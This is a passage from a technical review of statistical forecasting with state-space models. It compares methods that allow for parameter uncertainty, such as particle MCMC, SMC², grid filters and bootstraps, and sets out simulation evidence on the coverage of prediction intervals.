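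In linear models with normal noise, the forecaster can also sample the parameters without sampling the path. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler proposes new parameters, uses the Kalman filter to compute their likelihood, and accepts or rejects them by comparing their posterior density with that of the current parameters. This avoids the dependence on the path, but the forecaster has to choose the size of the proposed steps. Fearnhead and Sherlock report that Gibbs sampling did better than a joint update of this kind in a model outside this class, in which the rate of events switches between hidden levels.

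Gibbs sampling can also work when the observation equation is mildly nonlinear. In the volatility model, the sampler can propose a block of states from a normal approximation and accept or reject the whole block. When persistence was 0.8, the worst acceptance rate for blocks of 400 observations was above 1 per cent, but some blocks of 2,000 or more had acceptance rates below one in a hundred million.

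### Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo

If growth slows as the herd gets larger, the state equation is nonlinear and the Kalman filter is no longer exact. A particle filter represents the distribution of the state with many simulated values, called particles. Each year it moves every particle forward with the state equation and weights it by the probability density of the new count given that herd size. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so values that fit the count poorly tend to disappear. The average weight in each year estimates the density of that year's count given the earlier counts, and the product of these averages is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood.

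Particle MCMC uses this estimate in a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. From the current parameters $\theta$, the sampler proposes new parameters $\theta'$ and runs a particle filter to obtain a likelihood estimate $\hat L(\theta')$. If the proposal is symmetric, the sampler accepts with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\theta')\,\hat L(\theta')}{p(\theta)\,\hat L(\theta)}\right\}$$

and otherwise keeps $\theta$. Andrieu and colleagues proved in 2010 that the draws converge to the exact posterior even if the particle filter is small, as Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011), in *SMC^2*, explain. The sampler must keep the old estimate $\hat L(\theta)$ until it accepts a new proposal. Recalculating the estimate in every round would look like an improvement but would lose this guarantee.

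Using too few particles can still make the sampler impractically slow. If the likelihood estimate for the current parameters happens to be 20 times too high, the sampler will accept an equally good proposal with an accurate estimate only 5 per cent of the time, so it may stay at the same parameters for many iterations. *The Block-Correlated Pseudo Marginal Sampler for State Space Models* (2021) cites a rule for balancing speed against accuracy. The number of particles should be chosen so that the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is between 1 and 3, depending on how good the proposals are.

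This variance grows in proportion to the length of the series, so a longer series needs more particles. If 200 particles are enough for 40 counts, 400 counts will need about 2,000. A sampler may need tens of thousands of rounds, and each round then takes 100 times as long, because the filter has ten times as many particles and ten times as many counts to process.

Particle Gibbs, a variant, uses the particle filter to draw a path of states and then draws the parameters given that path. It is convenient when the parameter draw has a simple formula, but dependence between the path and the parameters can slow it down, as in ordinary Gibbs sampling.

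### Updating the forecast with SMC²

Ordinary MCMC has to start again when a new count arrives. SMC², short for sequential Monte Carlo squared, instead updates the existing draws. It keeps many parameter values and attaches a separate particle filter to each of them. The version by Chopin and colleagues has these steps:

1. Draw the parameter values from the prior and give them equal weights.
2. When a count arrives, advance every particle filter by one year. Multiply the weight of each parameter value by its filter's estimate of the density of the new count.
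3. If a few parameter values hold most of the weight, resample them in proportion to their weights. Then move each one with a particle MCMC step to restore variety.

Step 3 usually tests the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where the $w$ are the weights. It equals the number of parameter values if their weights are equal and falls to 1 if a single value has all the weight. A common rule is to resample when it drops below half the number of values. To forecast, the program draws parameter values with probability proportional to their weights, draws a state from the filter attached to each, and simulates forward.

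Step 3 takes a lot of computation because every move needs a new particle filter that starts from the first observation. These moves become rarer as the series grows, but the filters need more particles. Chopin and colleagues calculate that the total computing time grows with the square of the series length. The time grows only in proportion to the length for models in which an exact filter replaces the particle filters. Memory is less of a problem, since forecasting requires only the latest particles.

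In a test on 1,000 simulated daily returns, Chopin and colleagues ran a particle filter for each of 1,000 parameter values. Each filter started with 100 particles, and the program added more whenever the acceptance rate fell below 20 per cent. A large jump in volatility around day 400 made this happen in every run. The runs took between 1.5 and 7 hours on one processor of a 2008 desktop computer. The filters can run in parallel, and the researchers considered a hundredfold speed-up plausible with suitable hardware.

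To add particles, the original SMC² method replaces each filter with a larger one and adjusts the weights, which makes the weights more unequal and can trigger more resampling. *Towards automatic calibration of the number of state particles* (2015) proposes building each larger filter around a path from the old one, which takes less computing time. *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for online inference in stochastic epidemic models* (2025) applies SMC² to epidemics, where case reports arrive daily and the infection rates are unknown.

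### Parameters in the state vector

In 1998 Genshiro Kitagawa proposed a simpler approach, which treats the unknown parameters as additional states that never change. One filter then estimates the states and parameters together, and its output includes the parameter uncertainty. *Sequential Monte Carlo Smoothing with Parameter Estimation* (2016) calls this approach the most general method for estimating states and parameters as data arrive.

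The approach tends to fail with an ordinary particle filter because each particle keeps the parameter values it receives at the start. Each resampling eliminates some of these values and adds no new ones. In the test by Chopin and colleagues, a filter with 100,000 particles had collapsed to a single particle by about day 700. From then on, its forecasts were effectively plug-in forecasts based on the surviving parameter value.

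A common remedy is to add a small random shock to the parameters in each period. This keeps the particles varied, but it changes the model. In the drift example, the variance of the drift was 0.025 after 40 yearly changes. If the filter lets the drift change by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 each year, it gradually discounts old data, and the variance settles at about 0.049 no matter how long the record is. Ten years ahead, the drift then adds 4.9 to the forecast variance instead of 2.5. If the artificial shocks continue during the forecast period, it adds 5.8.

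In 2001, Liu and West proposed a version that adds noise to the parameter values but preserves their mean and variance. Chopin and colleagues found that it still introduced a bias that was hard to quantify, and in their test it underestimated the tails of the forecast distribution at the large jump. In some models, the filter can redraw the parameters from a short summary of each particle's past. Chopin and colleagues cite evidence that these filters also degenerate, though possibly more slowly.

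Kitagawa (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter*, returns to a 1987 method that divides the possible values of the states and parameters into a grid and calculates the probability of each cell, instead of using random particles. Parameters can stay constant, with no artificial noise added, because the filter keeps every cell and updates its probability. The likelihood is also smooth, whereas a particle filter's estimate of it jumps as the parameters change, which makes it hard to maximize.

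For a local level model with 500 observations, a grid of 400 points took 0.16 seconds to estimate the process-noise variance to within about 1 per cent of its most accurate value. A particle filter with a million particles took 137 seconds, and its estimates still varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 8 per cent.

The computation a grid requires grows exponentially with the number of states and parameters. A radar-tracking model with four states needed 6.25 million cells, and evaluating its likelihood took over four minutes. Doubling the resolution of the two position states raised this to half an hour. Kitagawa considers the method practical for up to about four dimensions, and each unknown parameter counts as one. One example reaches that limit with a single hidden level and three unknown parameters. For linear models with normal noise, putting only the parameters on a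 grid and using a Kalman filter for the states takes much less computation.

### Corrections that start from maximum likelihood

Other methods keep the maximum likelihood estimate and add an allowance for its error. Most were designed for the error variance of a hidden state. To forecast an observation, the forecaster applies the same formulas to the forecast mean $m(\theta)$ and variance $V(\theta)$.

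Ansley and Kohn's correction of 1986 assumes that small errors in the parameters change the forecast mean roughly in a straight line. Pfeffermann and Tiller, in *Bootstrap Approximation to Prediction MSE for State-Space Models with Estimated Parameters*, restate it as the plug-in variance plus one extra term. For a single parameter it becomes

$$V(\hat\theta) + \left(\frac{dm}{d\theta}\right)^2 \text{Var}(\hat\theta)$$

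In the drift example, the slope is $h$ and the variance of the estimate is 1/40, so the correction gives exactly the Bayesian answer, $h + h^2/40$. Finding the slope takes only a few extra runs of the Kalman filter. But the correction uses $V(\hat\theta)$ rather than averaging $V(\theta)$ over plausible parameter values, so it misses the widening that comes from the shape of $V(\theta)$.

Hamilton's method includes parameter uncertainty by drawing many parameter values from the normal distribution that approximates the estimation error in long series, then running the Kalman filter on the original data with each of them. Averaging over the draws gives the two terms described earlier, filter uncertainty and parameter uncertainty.

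The normal distribution is often a poor approximation for variances. With $\hat q = 0.25$ and a standard error of 0.21, about 12 per cent of normal draws would be negative. Drawing the logarithm of $q$ from a normal distribution instead avoids negative values but produces some very large ones, which raise the average $q$ to about 0.36. Pfeffermann and Tiller simulated local level series of length 40 and found that the estimates were far from normal even on the logarithmic scale, with a long tail towards zero. With series of length 100, the distribution was closer to normal, but standard tests still rejected normality.

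Helske corrects the same kind of draws by importance sampling. Each draw $\theta_i$ gets a weight equal to its prior density times its likelihood, divided by its density under the normal approximation. The probability that the future count is below some value $b$ is then approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Phi\left(\dfrac{b - m(\theta_i)}{\sqrt{V(\theta_i)}}\right)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A computer can search for the values of $b$ that give 2.5 and 97.5 per cent, which are the ends of the interval. With enough draws, this gives the full Bayesian forecast, and the interval need not be symmetric. The draws are also independent, so there is no chain to check for convergence. The method works poorly if the estimate is close to the edge of its permitted range, because a few draws can then have nearly all the weight.

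### Two bootstraps

Pfeffermann and Tiller estimate the parameter uncertainty by repeating the whole estimation on simulated data. Their parametric bootstrap has these steps:

1. Estimate $\hat\theta$ from the original series.
2. Simulate a new series of the same length from the model with $\hat\theta$.
3. Estimate the parameters again from the simulated series, giving $\theta^*$.
4. Run the filter on the simulated series twice, once with $\theta^*$ and once with $\hat\theta$, and square the difference between the two state estimates.
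5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and average the results.

In the simulated data $\hat\theta$ is the true parameter value, so the squared differences measure the effect of estimation error. The bootstrap also corrects the filter's variance. If that variance is 0.64 with $\hat\theta$ but averages only 0.58 with the re-estimated parameters, estimation seems to lower it by 0.06, so the corrected value is 0.70. This correction is necessary because the bias in the filter's variance is of order $1/n$, the same order as the parameter uncertainty term that the plug-in method omits.

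Rodriguez and Ruiz use the same first three steps but then run the filter with $\theta^*$ on the original series. They average the resulting filter variances and add the average squared distance between the new state estimates and the original one. This is Hamilton's calculation, with parameter values drawn from the bootstrap instead of a normal distribution.

The choice of series to filter matters because the effect of a parameter error depends on the recent data. In the earlier example, $q$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45. If the two values implied the same level until the latest count missed its forecast by 3, the two levels now differ by 0.85, which gives a variance of 0.18 between them. For a typical miss, the variance is only about 0.03. Running the filter on the original series captures the effect of the surprising count, whereas running it on simulated series averages over many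 different endings, most of which have no such large miss.

The simulated series therefore measure the method's average accuracy. Someone issuing an interval today usually wants the uncertainty of the present forecast, which the original series shows. Rodriguez and Ruiz call this distinction irrelevant for models with constant matrices. That is true of the filter's own variance, but the example shows that the parameter term can depend on the data even in the local level model.

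Running the filter on the original series also saves one filter run per simulated series. Rodriguez and Ruiz describe the saving in computing time as large, but both methods still re-estimate the parameters for each simulated series, which can take dozens of filter runs each time. Both methods also have a version that does not assume normal noise and builds the simulated series from reshuffled forecast errors.

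A bootstrap needs no prior and works with almost any estimation method. Pfeffermann and Tiller applied theirs to a model of employment in the District of Columbia with 18 unknown parameters. They estimated only three by maximum likelihood and the rest from separate survey information, so they could not have used the formulas of Ansley and Kohn or Hamilton.

The bootstrap is least reliable when an estimate lies at the edge of its range. If $\hat q = 0$, every simulated series has a constant level and most of the new estimates are also zero, so the bootstrap mostly repeats the original error. Helske cites a proof by Andrews that bootstraps can be inconsistent in such cases, meaning that even unlimited data would not make them accurate. The likelihood may also have several peaks, so each re-estimation may need several starting values. For these reasons, Helske considers the general use of bootstraps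 for time series somewhat questionable.

Researchers still use bootstrap methods for large models. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *The kinematics of global warming*, fitted a model with a hidden temperature level, warming rate and acceleration to five monthly temperature records, four of them going back to the 1880s. They re-estimated the parameters on every bootstrap sample and also drew random paths for the hidden states, so their intervals include uncertainty about both the parameters and the states. The 90 per cent intervals for average acceleration over the past decade were above zero in all five records.

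### Choosing a method

| Method | What it averages over | Main assumptions | Cost | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate model | The noise scale | Linear, normal noise, fixed $q$ or $\delta$ | One filter run | Yes |
| Gibbs sampling | All parameters and paths of states | Linear with normal noise, for exact path draws | Thousands of filter runs, with correlated draws | Yes |
| Particle MCMC | All parameters and paths of states | States can be simulated and observation densities calculated | Thousands of particle-filter runs | Yes |
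| SMC² | All parameters and states, updated with each observation | Same as particle MCMC | Total time grows with the square of the series length | Yes |
| Particle filter with parameters as states | Parameters and states, until the particles collapse | Often needs artificial parameter drift | One large particle-filter run | Yes |
| Grid filter | All parameters and states | About four dimensions in total | Exponential in the number of dimensions | Yes |
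| Ansley and Kohn's correction | Small errors in the estimates | Roughly linear effects, estimates away from the edge | A few filter runs | No |
| Hamilton's draws | A normal distribution around the estimates | Approximately normal estimation errors | Hundreds or thousands of filter runs | Not explicitly |
| Importance sampling | The posterior of the parameters | Normal approximation close to the posterior | Hundreds or thousands of filter runs | Yes |
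| Bootstrap with filter on simulated series | Re-estimated parameters and simulated data | Fitted model close to the truth, estimates away from the edge | Hundreds of re-estimations | No |
| Bootstrap with filter on original series | Re-estimated parameters, given the actual data | Same as the other bootstrap | Hundreds of re-estimations, fewer filter runs | No |

Pfeffermann and Tiller objected in the early 2000s that full Bayesian calculations were very slow for complex models. Computing time is no longer a reason to prefer a plug-in forecast for a model as small as the local level model, but it is still a serious constraint for nonlinear models with long series or many states.

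Software can be an obstacle even when the calculation is fast. Helske's R package KFAS produces prediction intervals for counts and other non-normal data, but its standard algorithm treats the parameters as known, so users have to supply the parameter draws themselves. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting that includes Bayesian state-space models, still lists the lack of unified software among the field's open problems.

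## Simulations in which the truth is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the parameters, generates herd sizes and counts from the model, and gives each forecasting method only the counts. Because the researcher knows the true herd sizes, they can compare a method's forecast variance with its actual errors, or check how often its 95 per cent intervals contain the outcome. Most studies repeat this for about 1,000 series, which gives the measured coverage a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points if the true coverage is 95 per cent.

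These experiments isolate the effect of estimating the parameters, because the fitted model usually has the correct form. They are a poor guide to the total error of real forecasts, where the model is always wrong to some degree. The results also depend on the parameter values chosen. A plug-in forecast may do well when the signal-to-noise ratio $q$ is 0.25 and badly when it is 0.01, where the estimate of $q$ is often exactly zero.

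### Stated and true variance of the level

Several teams have studied the local level model with an observation-noise variance of 1 and $q = 0.25$. Rodriguez and Ruiz tested predictions of the next period's level in a 2010 working paper and, with revised calculations, in a 2012 journal article. Pfeffermann and Tiller tested estimates of each period's level based on the whole series. The table shows the average percentage error in each method's stated variance for series of 40 observations. A minus sign means the stated variance was too low.

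| Method | Next level, 2010 | Next level, 2012 | Level in every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −8.0 | −13.6 | −18.5 |
| Hamilton's draws | +20.5 | −6.9 | −9.5 |
| Bootstrap with filter on simulated series | −7.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |
| Bootstrap with filter on original series | −1.5 | −1.9 | not tested |

With 100 observations, the plug-in shortfall was between 6.5 and 7.6 per cent in all three experiments, and with 500 it was about 1 per cent in both versions of Rodriguez and Ruiz's study.

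The two versions calculate the true error differently, which may explain part of the gap between 8.0 and 13.6 per cent. In 2010, Rodriguez and Ruiz drew 10,000 possible levels for each series and period from the exact distribution given the counts, and averaged their squared distances from the estimate. In 2012, Rodriguez and Ruiz used a formula for the error of a filter that has the wrong parameters. Suppose the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction $K$ of each forecast error. The old error in the level shrinks by a factor of $1-K$, the latest counting error adds $K$ times its own size, and the herd then changes by a new shock. Once the filter has settled, the error variance $M$ of the predicted level satisfies

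$$M = (1-K)^2 M + K^2 + q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = \frac{K^2 + q}{K(2-K)}$$

where $q$ is the true value and $K$ comes from the estimated one. The correct $K$, 0.390, gives 0.640, which is the variance the filter reports when it has the true parameters. Any other $K$ gives a larger error.

The result for Hamilton's method changed sign between the working paper and the 2012 article. In the article, Rodriguez and Ruiz substituted the plug-in variance whenever the method drew a negative variance, which may explain the change. The 2012 figure is also closer to Pfeffermann and Tiller's, so the 20.5 per cent overstatement in the working paper is weak evidence against the method.

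Each team's own bootstrap came closest to the truth in that team's experiment. In 2010, Rodriguez and Ruiz found that Pfeffermann and Tiller's bootstrap barely improved on the plug-in variance, and in 2012 they found that it removed less than half of the shortfall. Pfeffermann and Tiller found that it removed almost all of the shortfall. The two teams estimated slightly different quantities, but the pattern is a reason to give more weight to comparisons by researchers who developed neither method.

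Rodriguez and Ruiz also tested the model in which the observation-noise variance depends on the previous forecast error. With 40 observations, the plug-in variance was 15.4 per cent too low in the working paper and 16.5 per cent too low in the article. The variance from their own bootstrap was within about 2 per cent of the true value in both. When they replaced the normal observation noise with skewed noise, the plug-in variance in the article was still 16.3 per cent too low, so the result does not depend on normal errors.

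### Large errors in single series

An average shortfall of 14 per cent can hide much larger errors in both directions. Suppose again that the true value of $q$ is 0.25, and that a short series is equally likely to give an estimate of 0.05 or 0.45. Assume for simplicity that the agency knows the observation-noise variance. The formula above gives the true error in each case.

| Estimated $q$ | Stated variance of next level | True variance | Coverage of 95% interval for the level | Coverage of 95% interval for the count |
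|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.806 | 72.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.45 | 0.933 | 0.659 | 98.0% | 96.6% |

The stated variance is 69 per cent too low in the first case and 41 per cent too high in the second, so the average error is −14 per cent. Average coverage for the level is only 85 per cent, whereas it would have been 93 per cent if every stated variance had been 14 per cent too low. Intervals that are too wide can't make up for those that are too narrow, because coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent.

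Pfeffermann and Tiller measured this scatter. With 40 observations, the root mean square error was 34 per cent of the true variance for both the plug-in estimate and their bootstrap, because the bootstrap removed the bias but made the estimates more variable. Even with the bootstrap, an agency with one record of 40 counts would therefore state a variance that is typically off by about a third. With 100 observations, the error was 18 per cent for the plug-in estimate and 17 per cent for the bootstrap.

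They repeated the experiment with skewed noise from gamma distributions. The plug-in estimate's bias hardly changed, at −18.3 per cent, but its root mean square error rose to 39 per cent.

### From the level to the next count

When $q = 0.25$, the level contributes 0.640 of the next count's forecast variance of 1.640. If the stated variance of the level is 8.0 per cent too low, the forecast variance is too low by 0.051, or 3.1 per cent, and the interval for the count is only 1.6 per cent too narrow.

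| Shortfall in the level's variance | Shortfall in the count's variance | Interval for the level too narrow by | Interval for the count too narrow by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 13.6% | 5.3% | 7.0% | 2.7% |

In general, the percentage shortfall in the count's variance one year ahead is the percentage shortfall in the level's variance multiplied by the level's share of the total variance, $P/(P+1)$. This share is also the filter's weight on the newest forecast error. It is 0.27 when $q = 0.1$, 0.39 when $q = 0.25$ and 0.62 when $q = 1$. The same percentage error in the level's variance therefore matters more for forecasting the count when the herd changes a lot from year to year.

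This calculation assumes that the observation-noise variance is correct. In practice the agency estimates it from the same counts, and an estimate that is too low narrows the interval further. An error in the estimate of $q$ matters more at longer horizons.

### Intervals for future observations

dos Santos and Franco (2017), in *Bootstrap for correcting the mean square error of prediction and smoothed estimates*, tested intervals for future observations directly. They generated 1,000 series from the local level model for each combination of sample size and $q$, and forecast 1, 5 and 15 periods ahead. The table gives the results for 50 observations. The widths are relative to the width of the correct interval when the parameters are known, which follows from the three-part variance formula. The bootstrap columns are for their parametric method, which simulates future observations with each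 set of re-estimated parameters.

| $q$ | Periods ahead | Plug-in width | Plug-in coverage | Bootstrap width | Bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −2.8% | 91.3% | +2.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 5 | −2.2% | 93.8% | +2.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.1 | 15 | −3.0% | 91.8% | +1.3% | 92.6% |
| 1.0 | 1 | −2.1% | 92.4% | +0.9% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 5 | −3.1% | 92.5% | −0.7% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 15 | −3.0% | 91.1% | −0.9% | 91.3% |

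The plug-in intervals are 2 to 3 per cent too narrow on average, close to the figures calculated above for $q = 0.25$. If every interval were 3 per cent too narrow, coverage would be 94.3 per cent, but the average in the table is 92.2 per cent. We would expect this further loss of coverage if the widths vary from series to series and the estimated parameters also shift the centre of the interval.

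For the same reason, matching the average width of the intervals with known parameters is not enough to reach 95 per cent coverage. The bootstrap intervals are about that wide, but they contain only 93.0 per cent of outcomes on average. A forecaster who has to estimate the parameters needs wider intervals.

Averaged over the six rows, the bootstrap raises coverage by less than one percentage point. Dos Santos and Franco tested three other bootstrap corrections and concluded that correcting the variance does not seem to affect coverage. They report that Rodriguez and Ruiz reached similar results in a 2009 study of a bootstrap for observation intervals. The claim of no effect is slightly too strong for the shortest series, where all four corrections did at least as well as the plug-in method one period ahead. But the gain is small, and with 500 observations every method had coverage between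 93.8 and 95.5 per cent.

Allowing for parameter uncertainty does not correct for a wrong noise distribution. dos Santos and Franco also generated observation noise from a strongly skewed gamma distribution and fitted the usual normal model. With 500 observations, $q = 0.1$ and a forecast one period ahead, the plug-in intervals had good overall coverage of 95.6 per cent, but 3.8 per cent of outcomes fell outside one end of the interval and only 0.6 per cent outside the other. The parametric bootstrap, which also used normal noise in its simulations, gave 3.6 and 0.8 per cent. A manager who worries mainly about very high or very low counts could be badly misled by such intervals, even though their overall coverage looks right.

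### Short seasonal series

Parameter uncertainty had a much larger effect in the experiment by Snyder and colleagues. They used the additive Holt-Winters model, a form of exponential smoothing with a level, a growth rate and a seasonal pattern. Their Bayesian simulation drew the error variance and the three smoothing constants from an approximate posterior, then simulated future values. They measured coverage as a percentage of the stated probability, so a 95 per cent interval that contains 76 per cent of outcomes scores 80.

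| Series | Observations | Plug-in | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 76 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 90 | 95 |

These scores are averages over intervals with stated probabilities of 90, 95 and 99 per cent. For the quarterly 95 per cent intervals alone, actual coverage across the three sample sizes averaged about 76 per cent with the plug-in method and 86 per cent with Bayesian simulation.

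Snyder and colleagues generated only ten series for each combination of sample size, seasonal pattern, error variance and smoothing constants, so results for a single combination would be unreliable. Each row of the table covers 12 combinations, or 120 series. With that many series, a difference of two or three points could still be due to chance, but the 21-point difference for 16 quarters is almost certainly real.

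Sixteen quarters are very little data for this model, which has ten unknowns: a starting level, a starting growth rate, four seasonal terms, three smoothing constants and an error variance. The fitted model follows such a short record closely, so its errors within the sample are smaller than its forecast errors will be. The earlier example of ten counts with an unknown mean and variance has the same problem, but with fewer quantities to estimate.

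The Bayesian simulation was also incomplete because it kept the starting level, growth rate and seasonal terms fixed at estimates from the first three years, which are 12 of the 16 observations in the shortest series. Fixing them probably explains some of its remaining shortfall. The simulation also replaced negative draws of a smoothing constant with zero. No experiment in this section tests a forecast that averages over the full posterior of every unknown, so the results show what approximate corrections achieve. A full Bayesian forecast could do better or worse, depending on the prior.

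In the quarterly series, the plug-in coverage score fell from 88 at one quarter ahead to 78 at eight quarters, and the Bayesian score fell from 97 to 88. In the monthly series, the plug-in score fell from 82 at one month ahead to 77 at six months, then rose to 88 at 24 months. This rise does not indicate better forecasts, because by 24 months 22 per cent of the plug-in intervals contained every outcome in the test, compared with almost none at one month. Overestimating the smoothing constant for the growth rate makes intervals at long horizons extremely wide, and this may have happened in a minority of the series.

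Some of the Bayesian intervals were also too wide. For monthly series with 36 observations, half of them contained every outcome. Snyder and colleagues did not tabulate widths, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement in coverage came from intervals too wide to be useful.

The scores also depended on the true smoothing constants. When these were zero, so that the level, growth and seasonal pattern never changed, the quarterly scores were 86 for the plug-in method and 97 for Bayesian simulation. When the smoothing constant for the level was 0.8, they fell to 76 and 86. Replacing the normal errors with a mixture that produced occasional large ones changed the average scores by only one or two points.

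### Larger models for official statistics

Pfeffermann and Tiller also tested their bootstrap by simulation on the 18-parameter model of employment in the District of Columbia. They generated 10,000 series of 84 months from a version of the model with more irregular variation than the real series, and calculated the true error variance in the final month from these. They ran the bootstrap on 500 of them. The plug-in variance was 7.2 per cent too low for the trend and 4.0 per cent too low for seasonally adjusted employment, while the bootstrap variance was within about half a per cent of the true value for both. Here the bootstrap also lowered the root mean square error of the variance estimate, by 17 and 19 per cent respectively.

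A simulation based on the Dutch Labour Force Survey provides an independent comparison. The survey interviews each household five times at quarterly intervals, and Statistics Netherlands combines the answers from all five interviews in a state-space model to estimate monthly unemployment. In *State space time series modelling of the Dutch Labour Force Survey*, Bollineni-Balabay, van den Brakel and Palm (2017) generated 1,000 series from this model at each of several lengths, and up to 50,000 more to calculate the true error variance. The table shows the average percentage error in the stated error variance for the number of unemployed, using a version of the model that keeps the differences between interview rounds constant. Both bootstraps are parametric.

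| Months | Plug-in | Bootstrap with filter on original series | Bootstrap with filter on simulated series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | −7.1 | −9.8 | +4.4 |
| 80 | −2.1 | −7.3 | +4.9 |
| 114 | −2.4 | −6.4 | +3.3 |
| 200 | −1.3 | −4.9 | +6.3 |

Rodriguez and Ruiz's bootstrap, which filters the original series, did worse than no correction at every series length. In a longer 2016 version of the study, Bollineni-Balabay and colleagues say this refutes the claim that the bootstrap is superior to Pfeffermann and Tiller's method in a more complex model. The versions that reshuffle forecast errors instead of drawing normal noise were unstable on 48 months of data, with errors of −35 and +26 per cent.

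The explanation may be how the two bootstraps handle the filter's own variance. In the earlier example, re-estimation lowered that variance from 0.64 to 0.58. Pfeffermann and Tiller correct it upward to 0.70 before adding the parameter uncertainty, while Rodriguez and Ruiz add the parameter uncertainty to 0.58. Rodriguez and Ruiz's total is therefore below the plug-in variance of 0.64 whenever the parameter uncertainty is less than 0.06.

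Hamilton's method often failed in the Dutch model because some variances were close to zero, which made the estimates' standard errors impossible to calculate or enormous. In the one version of the model where the method worked, it overstated the variance by 15 per cent with 80 months of data and by 5 to 6 per cent with 114 or more.

Correcting for parameter uncertainty makes little practical difference for Statistics Netherlands. Without the correction, the model's standard errors are 24 per cent smaller than those from the survey alone. With it, they are still about 22 per cent smaller.

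### Why the effects differ in size

The choice of target explains part of the variation. If the agency also uses later counts to estimate past herd sizes, the correct variance is smaller than for the next year's herd, and wrong parameters distort it by a larger percentage. In the example where the estimate of $q$ is 0.05 or 0.45, the average shortfall is 14 per cent for the next level but 21 per cent for levels in the middle of a long series. Dos Santos and Franco found a shortfall of 23.4 per cent for such estimates with 40 observations. They also report a root mean square error of 19.4 per cent for the same case, but a root mean square error cannot be smaller than the size of the average error, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

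The measured error also depends on how it is averaged across series. Rodriguez and Ruiz calculated a percentage error for each series and averaged the percentages. Pfeffermann and Tiller divided the average error in the stated variance by a single true variance for all series. In the same example, dividing the average stated variance by the average true variance gives a shortfall of 19 per cent, instead of 14, for the next level.

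The effect of the forecast horizon depends on the model. In the local level model, which has no growth rate, plug-in coverage with 50 observations was about the same 15 periods ahead as one period ahead. The Holt-Winters model includes a growth rate, and the effect of an error in that rate on the forecast grows with every period, as with the estimated drift earlier.

The number of unknown parameters is a poor guide to how much they add to forecast uncertainty, unless we also know how much information the data hold about each one. In the employment model, 15 of the 18 parameters describe the survey's sampling errors, and Pfeffermann and Tiller could estimate these from eight separate panels of households with standard deviations of only about 0.04 to 0.05. The Dutch model uses five estimates of unemployment every month, along with survey-based estimates of their sampling variances. The Holt-Winters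 forecaster with 16 quarters of data has fewer parameters to estimate but much less information, and its plug-in intervals missed far more often.

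## Forecasts of real series: the share of each source and the record against outcomes

Errors in the model's equations and in inputs such as the weather, which the forecaster also has to predict, add uncertainty to real forecasts. Most of the simulations left out these two sources. Researchers have studied real forecasts by dividing the forecast variance among its sources and by comparing forecast intervals with later outcomes. The variance shares describe only the uncertainty implied by the model, so they can look precise even when the total variance is far too small.

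### Two ways to divide the variance

A linear approximation is the quicker method. In Dietze's version, each source contributes

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^2 \text{Var}(x)$$

to the forecast variance, where $f$ is the forecast and $x$ is an uncertain quantity such as a parameter, an input or the present state. Suppose each extra degree of winter cold reduces the herd by 20 animals, and the temperature forecast has a variance of 4. The weather then contributes $20^2 \times 4 = 1{,}600$. The approximation adds up such terms and assumes that the covariances between them are negligible.

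The formula also shows why an input that explains the past well can be a poor choice for forecasting. Suppose a model that uses winter temperature has a process-noise variance of 1,000, and uncertainty about the coming winter's temperature adds 1,600, for a total of 2,600. A model that uses the previous autumn's food supply explains less of the herd's history and has a process-noise variance of 2,000. But the agency already knows the food supply when it makes the forecast, so uncertainty about the input adds nothing to the 2,000, and the food model gives the better forecast.

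The other method is to simulate the forecast with one source of uncertainty, add the others one at a time, and record how much the variance rises at each step. It works for nonlinear models, but the order can affect the result. For example, suppose a herd is estimated at 100 animals, with a standard deviation of 50, and next year's growth factor averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, independent of the herd's size. Either source alone gives a forecast variance of 2,500, but together they give 5,625, because an error in the growth factor matters more if the herd is large. The extra 625 is assigned to the source added last, which therefore gets 56 per cent of the total while the other gets 44 per cent, although the two are equally important.

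The order in which sources are added also affects the share from parameter uncertainty in the local level model when its noise variances are unknown. If the forecaster adds parameter uncertainty before the noise, it contributes only the spread of forecast means, $\text{Var}[m(\theta)]$. If the forecaster adds it after the noise, it also contributes the difference between the average variance and the plug-in variance, which can be positive or negative. Averaging over every order would treat the sources equally, but with four sources it would require simulating 15 combinations.

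### A forest's carbon exchange over 16 days

Dietze applied both methods to an old-growth forest in northern Michigan, where instruments on a tower measure the exchange of carbon dioxide between the forest and the air every half-hour. The state-space model predicts the true exchange from its previous value, the air temperature and the sunlight. Dietze used Bayesian methods to fit the model to 16 days of data, then forecast the next 16 days. The forecast used 21 alternative weather forecasts to represent uncertainty about the inputs. The table gives each source's average share of the forecast variance.

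| Source | Half-hourly values, linear approximation | Half-hourly values, simulation | Cumulative total, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process noise | 81% | 73% | 4% |
| Weather inputs | 12% | 21% | 39% |
| Parameters | 4% | 6% | 57% |
| Initial state | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Both methods rank the sources in the same order for half-hourly values, but the weather's share is almost twice as large in the simulation as in the approximation. Dietze attributes the differences to nonlinear interactions, which the approximation leaves out. The simulation added the parameters before the weather, so the weather's share includes any interaction between the two.

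The initial state hardly matters because the exchange keeps only about 80 per cent of its value from one half-hour to the next. The variance due to an error in the starting value therefore falls by 35 per cent every half-hour, and only about 1 per cent of it remains after five hours.

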